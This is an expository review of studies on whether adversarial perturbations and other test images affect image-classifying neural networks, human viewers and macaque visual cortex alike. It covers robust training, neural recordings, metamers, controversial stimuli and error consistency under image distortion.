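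Deep networks learn features instead of one weight per pixel, but training them to resist perturbations also pushes them to drop non-robust features. An attacker then has to change a more robust feature, such as an outline or a patch of fur, which people are more likely to see. Gaziv and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attacks on robust networks appeared, on inspection, to engage human perception. The training makes this effect likely but doesn't guarantee it, because people may ignore a feature that survives small perturbations.

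The size of the perturbation also matters. The most effective network in their experiments was trained to resist perturbations with a Euclidean size of 3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the team attacked it with perturbations of up to 30. Small changes don't fool such a network, so the attacker has little choice but to make large ones, which the higher limit allows.

### Choosing among nine animals

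The 119 participants worked online. On each trial, a picture about 6 degrees wide appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200. Participants then chose, with no time limit, from nine buttons in random positions: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The team used occasional trials with a plain blue circle or triangle to measure how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

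The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other three were trained to resist perturbations with a Euclidean size of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively. Some attacks only pushed the picture away from its original class, while others pushed it towards one of the other eight classes.

With untargeted perturbations of size 30 from the network trained to resist perturbations of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had only a very weak effect. With targeted perturbations from networks trained at size 3 or 10, people chose the target about 60% of the time, while those from the ordinary network did not make people more likely to choose the target. A separately trained robust network of the same type was disrupted as often as people were by perturbations about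 half as large. This gap between people and networks is much narrower than in the earlier experiments.

The amount of adversarial training made a difference. Gaziv and colleagues estimated how large a perturbation had to be before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. The estimate was 9 for the network trained to resist perturbations of size 3, 11 for the one trained at size 10, and 196 for the one trained at size 1. The last figure is higher than the 47 estimated for blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. Both 47 and 196 are well outside the range the team says it used for the estimate, so they are best read as "hardly any effect".

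The failure of the ordinary network doesn't contradict the 2018 result. Gaziv and his co-authors attacked one network at a time instead of an ensemble of ten, and the original animal was always among the nine answers, so a slight bias towards another class would seldom change people's answers.

### Comparing perturbations of different kinds

The 60% figure is not directly comparable with the 4 to 9 points of 2018 or the 52% of 2023, because the experiments limited their perturbations differently. The earlier ones capped the change to each pixel value, while Gaziv and colleagues capped the Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table converts the limits for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. For the first three rows, the Euclidean size is the most that the cap allows, reached only if every value changes by the full amount.

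| Experiment | Largest change to one value (0 to 255) | Euclidean size (values from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 paired task, smallest perturbation | 2 | up to 3.0 |
| 2023 paired task, largest perturbation | 16 | up to 24.3 |
| 2018 brief presentation | 32 | up to 48.7 |
| Robust networks, main results | no separate cap | 30 |

The 2018 perturbations could be the largest of all by Euclidean size, although they had a far smaller effect. But a Euclidean limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in part of the picture. A perturbation of size 30 alters each value by about 20 levels if it is spread evenly, but it could instead alter a tenth of the picture by about 62 levels and leave the rest unchanged. That is enough to draw an eye or a beak in fairly strong contrast, which would not be possible if each value could change by at most 32 levels.

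The number of pixels also matters. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, a perturbation with an ε of 8 has a Euclidean size of at most 1.7, yet it can change what some of the photographs seem to show.

The fairest comparison is therefore within the experiment, between ordinary and robust networks with the same perturbation limit, pictures and task. It shows that adversarial training greatly changes how a network's perturbations affect people. It is an open question how the best of these perturbations would compare with those from 2018 under a common limit.

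A Euclidean limit of 30 also allows large changes to an image. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, cite work by Tramèr and colleagues in which pasting in a target object fooled people once the limit exceeded 20, with no model of vision to guide the attack. The blending control in the nine-animal experiment doesn't really test this, because typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. A limit of 30 therefore moves one picture less than a quarter of the way towards another and adds only a faint trace of the second. A small, well-placed cutout of a bird's head would have been a tougher control. Still, some effect on people appears at a size of about 9, where pasting is harder.

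### Fooled, or shown a different animal?

Suppose a perturbed photograph of a dog has something like a beak and feathers, and most people call it a bird. That answer may well be correct, despite the original label, if we judge by what people see when they have plenty of time. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, did little to bring back the original answers, so many of the pictures would probably look like the target to an unhurried viewer too.

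Some of Gaziv and colleagues' results also suggest that the perturbations depict the target. They repeated the targeted attack starting from different kinds of picture. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting photographs showed the same nine kinds of animal but came from another source, and 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. When the starting picture was random noise, the rate rose to 70%. Noise has no correct class, so if most people pick "frog" for it, the perturbation probably looks like a frog. However, the team reports that the pictures made from noise were unconvincing for some classes, and forced choice allows people to pick a class that they don't really see.

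Even so, the results show something new about human vision. Some pictures that people see as birds or crabs are much closer to a given dog photograph than other photographs are. Because people's answers survive random changes of size 30, it had seemed reasonable to think that they survive any change that small. The finding holds whether one says that the viewer was fooled or that the picture changed. The distinction does matter for the question of shared mistakes, because a robust network that labels a picture "bird" when people also see a bird has not made a mistake by human standards.

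Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Three people labeled those 2,629, and the team used their labels to estimate human accuracy on the full set. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, which implies that the three raters were right on about 64% of the 2,629.

The 90.5% is an estimate of how well people do on images designed to fool a network, not of how well they would do if someone could attack them directly. Not all the errors were due to the attack, since the raters also made mistakes on the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, but they labelled the clean versions second, so having already seen the attacked ones may have helped them.

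When the team left out the 727 pictures it had judged invalid, estimated human accuracy rose to 96.5% and the network's rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human figure had to rise, because the team kept a picture if two of its four raters (three people and GPT-4) or one confident person had labelled it correctly. The network still fails on about a fifth of the remaining pictures, and people can recognise most of those. Attacks on a robust network therefore produce some pictures that have changed for both people and the network, and others that have changed only for the network.

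### Recordings from monkeys

If robust networks share features with primate vision, perturbations computed on these networks should also change activity in the visual cortex. Most tests of this prediction use recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, at the end of the ventral stream.

The results with ordinary networks were discouraging. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and noise to look like a human face. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained a classifier to tell from the neurons' responses whether a clean face was human or monkey, which it did with about 98% accuracy. They counted an altered face as a success if the classifier assigned it to the target species.

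The team tried an attack much like the one from 2018, using an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks. It was "essentially ineffective" on both monkey neurons and human viewers, even with a typical change of 28 levels per pixel value. People saw each picture for 1.5 seconds, which might explain their resistance, but the monkeys saw it for only 100 milliseconds. However, the measure counted only faces that changed category altogether, so it may have been too coarse to detect a bias of a few points, like the one found in people in 2018.

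The methods that worked relied less on neural networks as models of vision than the later summary by Veerabadran and colleagues suggests. In the hardest direction, from human to monkey, the best method used a program that learns to translate one kind of picture into another, and 21% of its images succeeded. Images made with a network fitted to neurons from one of the monkeys succeeded 19% of the time. As a control, the translation program's changes were also applied upside down, and 16% of those images succeeded, which is uncomfortably close. In the other two directions, blending the picture with a picture from the target class worked best.

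Guo and colleagues used a robust network and much smaller changes. They wanted to know how far a perturbation of a given size could move the response of a single recording site. For site i with response r, they defined its sensitivity as

sᵢ(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ,

where σᵢ is the spread of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. Dividing by σᵢ makes it possible to compare neurons, measured in spikes per second, with units in a network.

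Nobody can compute the maximum for a real neuron, so the team worked toward it over six days. They fitted the network to 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex, used it to compute perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and used the responses to improve the fit for the next day. For the smallest perturbations, the effect grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth.

The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the usual view that primate vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks, and their true sensitivity can only be higher, because the search on neurons used an imperfect model. With perturbations of size 4 on average, the team could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally responds to its most preferred class. With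 a size of 10, activity rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred class.

People seem to barely notice changes that affect the neurons' responses. In a separate test, 50 people saw pairs of pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. For perturbations of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Guo and colleagues suggest that human recognition may be less robust than it looks, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons when it combines the responses of many. The second explanation is quite plausible, because an attack on one site only has to change that site's response, while a person's answer presumably depends on a large population of neurons, most of which the attack was not designed to affect.

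The finding makes the small biases at an ε of 2 in the paired task less surprising, because those perturbations had a Euclidean size of at most 3, well within the range that changes the responses of IT neurons. But it doesn't explain the biases, since the perturbations came from ordinary networks that weren't fitted to monkey data. Equal sensitivity also doesn't imply the same features, because a neuron and a network unit can respond by the same amount to completely different changes in the picture.

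Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested the direction of changes in neural activity as well as their size. In six two-day experiments on three monkeys, they tried to raise activity at chosen sites in a group of about ten without disturbing the others. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the sites. Overnight the software computed perturbations for new photographs, and on the second day the monkeys saw the perturbed photographs.

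In four of the experiments, which used more general target patterns, activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. The unintended movement on a single picture was about two-fifths as large. The researchers could barely see the perturbations. As a demonstration, they reproduced the logo of their university, MIT, in the activity of six sites, one column at a time.

The actual shifts were smaller than those the fitted network predicted, most of which were between 4 and 10 standard deviations. Part of the shortfall may come from the fitting, because efficiency was still five times lower than predicted when the team replaced the monkey with units from the same network and repeated the procedure in simulation. The study didn't measure behaviour, so it doesn't show that the monkeys saw anything different.

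These two studies of IT cortex used robust networks to design their perturbations, but without a comparison with ordinary networks, they can't show that adversarial training was the reason for their success. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite such a comparison from a 2026 preprint by Prince, Wang and colleagues, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*. According to Reznik and colleagues, robust networks gave stronger control over neurons in monkeys than non-robust ones did, which agrees with the behavioural results in people.

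### Decision variable correlation

However, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) found in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that adversarial training doesn't make networks more similar to monkeys in which pictures are easy or hard for them to classify.

Their measure is based on the idea that a choice between two classes depends on a single quantity, called the decision variable. For planes and cars, it might be how plane-like a picture seems, and the answer is "plane" above some threshold. The monkeys looked at the pictures without making choices, so Qian and colleagues estimated the decision variable from the monkeys' neural activity. They reduced this activity to the 25 dimensions along which it varied most, found the direction that best separated the two classes, and measured each picture's position along it. They did the same with the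 activity in a network's second-to-last layer.

The decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between these positions for two observers, computed separately within each class and then averaged over all pairs of classes. It is computed within each class because any two observers that can tell planes from cars will put the planes on one side and the cars on the other, which would produce a high correlation by itself. Among the planes alone, the correlation is high only if the planes that look least plane-like to one observer also look least plane-like to the other, so two observers can both be right 90% of the time and still have a DVC of zero.

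Noise in the recordings lowers any correlation. To correct for this, the team split each observer's neurons or units into halves and divided the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer. The data covered 100 neurons each from IT and the neighbouring area V4 in two macaques, and 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes.

| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
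| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

On average, the robust networks scored 0.02 lower than the ordinary ones, so adversarial training did not improve scores and may have lowered them slightly. The last row shows that robust networks agree closely with each other, so adversarial training leads them to a common solution, but one that differs from the monkeys'.

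This can be consistent with the success of robust networks in steering neurons and people, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. DVC compares the positions of different, unaltered pictures, while a perturbation experiment depends on how the response changes when one picture changes slightly in a particular direction. A network and a brain can position pictures differently and still respond in the same direction to small changes in many of them.

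Steering also requires much less agreement. If two decision variables have the same spread and a correlation of 0.27 that holds even at extreme values, a picture that is 10 standard deviations higher on one will be about 2.7 higher on the other. The correlation may not hold for perturbed pictures, but the calculation shows why an attacker with a poor model can still achieve a large effect if the variables are somewhat correlated and the attacker can change the model's variable by a large amount.

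The steering experiments on IT cortex had further advantages over DVC. Guo's team and Gaziv's both fitted the network to the neurons they wanted to control, which picks out whatever useful features the network has. DVC uses the features that best separate the classes, even if others are more like the monkey's. Gaziv's team also deliberately included many target patterns that the network predicted would be easy to produce, while DVC averages over every picture and pair of classes.

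The robust networks may also have differed. Qian and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, a public ranking. The ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues took from the same ranking were trained against perturbations with a cap on the change to each pixel. In the nine-animal experiment, perturbations from networks trained that way had much weaker targeted effects on people than those from networks trained with a Euclidean limit. If Qian's networks were of the same type, the DVC result may not apply to the networks whose perturbations have the strongest targeted effects on people. Qian's study also used only two monkeys and one set of artificially composed pictures, which is a narrow basis for a claim about primate vision, and Qian and colleagues warn against extending it to people without caution.

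A more basic reason not to expect adversarial training to raise DVC, as Reznik and colleagues point out, is that it constrains a network's outputs only for images very close to natural photographs. It trains the network to keep classifying a plane as a plane when its pixels change slightly, but does not directly train it to judge which of two quite different planes looks more typical.

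## Tests built to make networks and people disagree

Perturbations from a robust network can change what people report seeing, yet such networks still rank pictures quite differently from a monkey's visual cortex. Both findings can hold because a network can be "human-like" in several ways. It might respond to the same small changes as people, be unaffected by the same changes, or separate categories at the same boundaries. The perturbation experiments mostly test whether networks and people respond to the same changes. To test the other two similarities, researchers make images on which networks and people are likely to disagree.

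### Same reactions, different categories

Suppose a person tells dogs from cats by snout length, s, and says "dog" when s is above zero. A network also uses a faint fur texture, t, that people don't notice, and says "dog" when s + t is above zero. In ordinary photographs, s and t are both high for dogs and both low for cats, so the person and the network agree.

An attack that pushes this network towards "dog" raises both s and t. The rise in s also pushes the person towards "dog", so the network would look fairly human-like in a perturbation experiment.

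Suppose a dog has s = 3 and t = 3. If we lower s to −1 and raise t to 7, the network's score is still 6 and its answer is still "dog", but the person sees a cat. They disagree about the category even though both react to the snout in the same way. Ordinary photographs would never reveal this disagreement, because s and t rise and fall together in them.

Even if the network used only the snout, its boundary could still differ from the person's. If it answered "dog" only when s was above 2, every change to a picture would move its score exactly as much as the person's, but the two would disagree about every animal with s between 0 and 2.

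### Model metamers

An ordinary adversarial example relies on a change that a network reacts to and people mostly ignore. Metamers can reveal the opposite problem, where people notice a difference that a network mostly ignores. *MAME* describes metamers as physically different inputs that a system, such as a person or a model, processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same to people as pure yellow light.

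Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity a(x₀) that a photograph x₀ produced at one stage of a network. Starting from random noise, they then used the gradient to adjust the pixels of a new image x until the distance

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

was very small. In a feedforward network, everything after that stage depends only on the activity there, so a close match carries through to the final label. The team kept an image only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than chance and the network gave both the same label.

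People then saw each metamer, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 everyday categories. If a network ignores only what people also ignore when they name objects, people should put every metamer in the same category as its original photograph. The two don't have to look identical, since people may notice differences that don't change what the object is.

Metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks usually looked much like the photographs. People's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage, and at the last stages it was close to chance for all ten networks. Many of these late metamers looked like noise to people, but the networks classified them as well as they did the photographs. Four of the first five networks tested had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark of how well models predict neural activity, so a good score there doesn't prevent this failure.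 Training networks without labels, or on pictures that made them rely less on texture, didn't help either.

Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every visual network the team tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. However, people still had trouble with metamers from the networks' late layers, and choosing among 16 categories makes it possible to beat chance even when the picture is badly distorted.

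Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and people's recognition of its metamers was 0.31 (p = 0.099), which is too uncertain to establish a relationship or rule out a modest one. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally hard to fool, and people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's. The researchers therefore attribute the more recognisable metamers to something about adversarial training other than the robustness it produces.

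They also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The other networks' recognition predicted people's recognition well, so metamers that people could not recognise tended to be hard for other networks too. This correlation doesn't mean that people and other networks recognised equal numbers of metamers. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than something that all networks ignore and people notice. This fits the finding that perturbations computed on an ensemble can influence people.

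### How far a picture can change

A metamer reproduces a photograph's activity at a chosen stage. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for pictures that differ from a reference picture as much as possible at one stage but leave the network's final response nearly the same. If aₖ is the activity at stage k and u is the response of the output unit for a class such as "cup", the search tries to make

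‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x₀)‖ large and |u(x) − u(x₀)| small.

The method uses an evolutionary algorithm and an image generator trained on natural pictures. When the team maximised the pictures' pixel differences, mainly brightness and contrast changed. When they maximised differences at a middle stage, texture and colour changed most, and at a late stage the object might appear from another angle or more than once.

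Twenty-five people sorted the pictures into 12 classes. They recognised pictures from a robust ResNet-50 better than those from an ordinary one at every stage tested. But this advantage shrank at deeper stages, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier.

Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with a Euclidean limit "fails to increase the interpretability of high-level invariances". This overstates their results, because people still recognised the robust network's pictures better at the late stage. The training seems to help most with simple changes such as brightness, and less with changes in an object's pose.

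These changes still had some effect on the networks. In an earlier test on the robust network, the output units' responses fell by about a third on average when the team changed the pixels as much as possible. The generator also favours natural-looking pictures, so a less restricted search might have found images that people recognise less often. Networks trained with a cap on each pixel value may behave differently. Their pictures stayed recognisable to other networks at every stage, or even became easier to recognise, but were not tested on people.

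### Keeping the right label for too long

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searches for a change of at least a set Euclidean size that leaves the network's correct answer in place, whereas the usual attack looks for a small change that produces a wrong answer. Five people then tried to name the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, with "cannot tell" as an option. The table compares their results with those of the attacked network and a second network not used in the attack.

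| Euclidean size of the change | Attacked network correct | Second network correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 8% |

The human figures are very imprecise. The last one comes from 12 answers, so it must represent a single correct answer. Even so, people clearly became much worse at recognizing the objects, while the attacked network did not.

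The second network's results complicate the idea that each network ignores different things. It still labelled about half of the altered pictures correctly when people recognised almost none, whereas random noise of the same size cut its accuracy to 14.5%. The altered pictures must therefore contain information that both networks can use but people can't. This overlap mostly disappeared with larger photographs, of which a second network labelled only about a tenth correctly.

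Borji also attacked an adversarially trained network, which kept the right label every time, and concludes that this training doesn't solve the problem. But keeping the label after a very large change is a failure only if people can no longer recognise the picture. Replacing one photograph of a dog with another, for example, should leave the label as it was. The five participants saw only pictures made with an ordinary network, so the evidence for Borji's conclusion is incomplete. The metamer results suggest that pictures made with a robust network would be easier to recognise.

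### Images that divide two networks

Several networks may label ordinary photographs equally well but for different reasons. To find out which of them best predicts people's answers, researchers need images on which the networks give different ones. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, create such images by optimisation. For an image that network A should label a 7 and network B a 3, they start from noise and use the gradient to increase the score

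c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}.

Here p_A(7) is the probability network A gives that the image contains a 7. Each digit gets its own probability, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. Suppose A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.30 to "7". The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, so the score is 0.70. The team wanted at least 0.75, so the search would continue until B was more confident that the image contains no 7.

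A person who sees a 7 and no 3 agrees with A, and one who sees neither digit disagrees with both networks. Nobody can agree with both, so at least one network is wrong about what people see. Unlike the 2018 experiment with brief presentation, this method doesn't assume that an altered picture keeps its original label. Golan and colleagues regard an adversarial example as a special case, in which a network disagrees with the correct answer instead of with another network.

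One study compared nine models of digit recognition using images that two models classified as different digits. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each digit appeared in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. When both models were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no recognizable digit, which counts against both models. But if one was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like instead of only how to tell the digits apart, the image was almost always a readable digit, and it was the one the generative model had picked.

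A second experiment compared seven models with 60 people's judgments of small colour pictures. A model that combined classification with generative training predicted the judgments best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, these three models did not differ significantly.

None of the models in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, which is the best agreement possible given how much people differ from each other. Golan and colleagues estimated the ceiling's lower bound by measuring how well the other participants' average answer predicted each person's answers. The models' ranking depended on the images. On ordinary digits, the generative models predicted people's answers less well than the ordinary classifiers did.

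These images also show that resistance to small perturbations guarantees little about how a network will classify images very unlike familiar photographs. A robust network may still confidently label a meaningless pattern "horse".

### Four robust networks and 60 people

Meaningless patterns are an awkward test of where category boundaries lie, because a classifier learns to tell dogs from cats but not from things that aren't objects. Reznik and colleagues therefore made controversial images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, so that every image contained something like an object.

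They used four robust networks trained to resist perturbations with an ε of 4. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional, while ViT-B and Swin-L use self-attention. To make an image that network A labels a lion and network B a race car, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the generator's inputs to minimise

−log P_A(lion | x) − log P_B(race car | x).

The classes were four animals and four vehicles, which give 56 ways to assign two different classes to two networks. For each assignment and each of the six pairs of networks, the team kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008. Each of the 60 participants saw 168 images and chose between the two networks' labels, marking each choice as certain, hesitant or a guess. Ten people judged each image.

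The table shows how well networks and other people predicted a participant's choices.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made using that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made using two of the other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
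| One other participant, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the low scores in the first row. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four networks matched that classification 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice of the other participants matched about 93%.

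Reznik and colleagues also used a score that gives more weight to confident answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The score was reliably above zero for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 (0.10) and ConvNeXt-L (0.15), but not for the self-attention networks. So the convolutional networks had a weak tendency to be more confident when they agreed with people.

### What agreement at chance means

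On every image, the two networks give opposite answers and the participant has to choose one of the two answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one network. The agreement rates of the four networks must therefore average 50%, and the published figures do.

But an individual network could score above or below 50%. If one network's boundaries had matched people's, people would have agreed with it rather than the other networks on most of its images. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each network in turn, with as much disagreement between people as in the real data. The network used to generate the answers scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. The other three would then have had to average about 38% to keep the overall average at 50%.

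Each of the four networks lost about half of its contests, so none was clearly closer to people than the others. The losses also show that all four make confident mistakes about pictures that most people classify the same way. They don't show that the networks have learned nothing about human categories, because four excellent networks that made equally rare mistakes would also average 50% on images chosen for disagreement between two of them.

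The 17 further networks give a better estimate of the gap because the team did not use them to make or select the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, and averaged 14 percentage points below the agreement between two people (95% confidence interval 12 to 16). The networks that were harder to fool did not agree with people any more than the others did.

Two of these networks agreed with each other on 67.2% of the images, about as often as a network agreed with a person. If all networks sorted these images in the same way, and people did not, the networks should have agreed with each other more often. This fits the metamer results, where many of the differences between networks and people were specific to one network.

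The 14-point gap probably doesn't apply to ordinary pictures. All 21 networks were trained to resist the same kind of perturbation on ImageNet classes, so an image that two of them disagree on is likely to be hard for the rest, but nobody selected the images to be hard for people.

The study has other limits, some of which Reznik and colleagues point out. They used only one copy of each network, already trained by others, so they can't say whether differences between networks come from design, training or chance. They also didn't test any networks trained with a Euclidean limit, whose perturbations had the strongest targeted effects on people.

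People could also look at each image for as long as they wanted, which the paper does not list as a limitation. The extra time may have let them make sense of odd shapes that they would have misjudged at a glance, so part of the gap between networks and people could come from later processing in the brain. Repeating the new test with a brief presentation and a mask would show whether the networks then agree more with people.

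### Nobody can attack a person directly

Images made to expose a network's mistakes give an uneven comparison between networks and people, because nobody has made images to expose the mistakes of a particular person. The search by Reznik and colleagues tried 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds, or as many as 11,000 images to produce one. A search of that length on a person, at three seconds per image, would take more than nine hours. The person would also give only a button press for each image, while a network returns precise probabilities.

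According to Reznik and colleagues, Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological visual systems may also have adversarial vulnerabilities, which stay hidden because individual observers are so hard to target. If someone could optimise images against one participant, other people might disagree with that participant about half the time, as they did with the four networks. Reznik and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

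Guo and colleagues found sensitive recording sites in a monkey's brain, which are indirect evidence for hidden vulnerabilities. Wei and colleagues designed digits to make two particular people disagree, and these come close to controversial images for human viewers. But neither study found a clear picture that one person reliably gets wrong. Search methods that use people's responses may eventually do better, and *MAME* already uses human perceptual feedback to look for metamers.

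The same asymmetry applies to the 2018 and 2023 experiments, which used perturbations designed for networks. A perturbation of the same size designed for a particular person could have a larger effect, so the 52% choice rate at ε = 2 is not an upper limit on human vulnerability.

### Mistakes on blurred and noisy pictures

Blur, noise and low contrast make a fairer comparison in one respect, because they are not designed to mislead any particular observer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used existing data on how people and networks classify distorted photographs into 16 categories. They grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy and excluded the most extreme ones, where people were only guessing.

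One of their measures, error consistency, shows whether two observers tend to fail on the same pictures. It corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

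For almost all of the networks, people's mistakes matched other people's more than the network's. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than self-attention networks trained only on images, but this order reversed under severe distortion. Networks trained on images together with text were the most consistently similar to people. The self-attention networks often had the best accuracy on clear images but the least human-like errors under mild distortion, so a network's accuracy was a poor predictor of how human-like its errors were.

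Xu and colleagues infer that people share more visual features with each other than with networks. This is plausible, but error consistency is only indirect evidence for it, because two observers who use different features can still fail on the same pictures if those pictures are difficult. The comparison between people is also rather uncertain, since only four people saw each distortion at each level, which gives six pairs.

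Their second measure, how often two observers choose the same wrong label, is better evidence about shared features. Under mild distortion, several networks matched people's errors nearly as often as people matched each other's. A blurred picture can therefore suggest the same wrong object to a person and a network, even though nobody designed it to mislead either.
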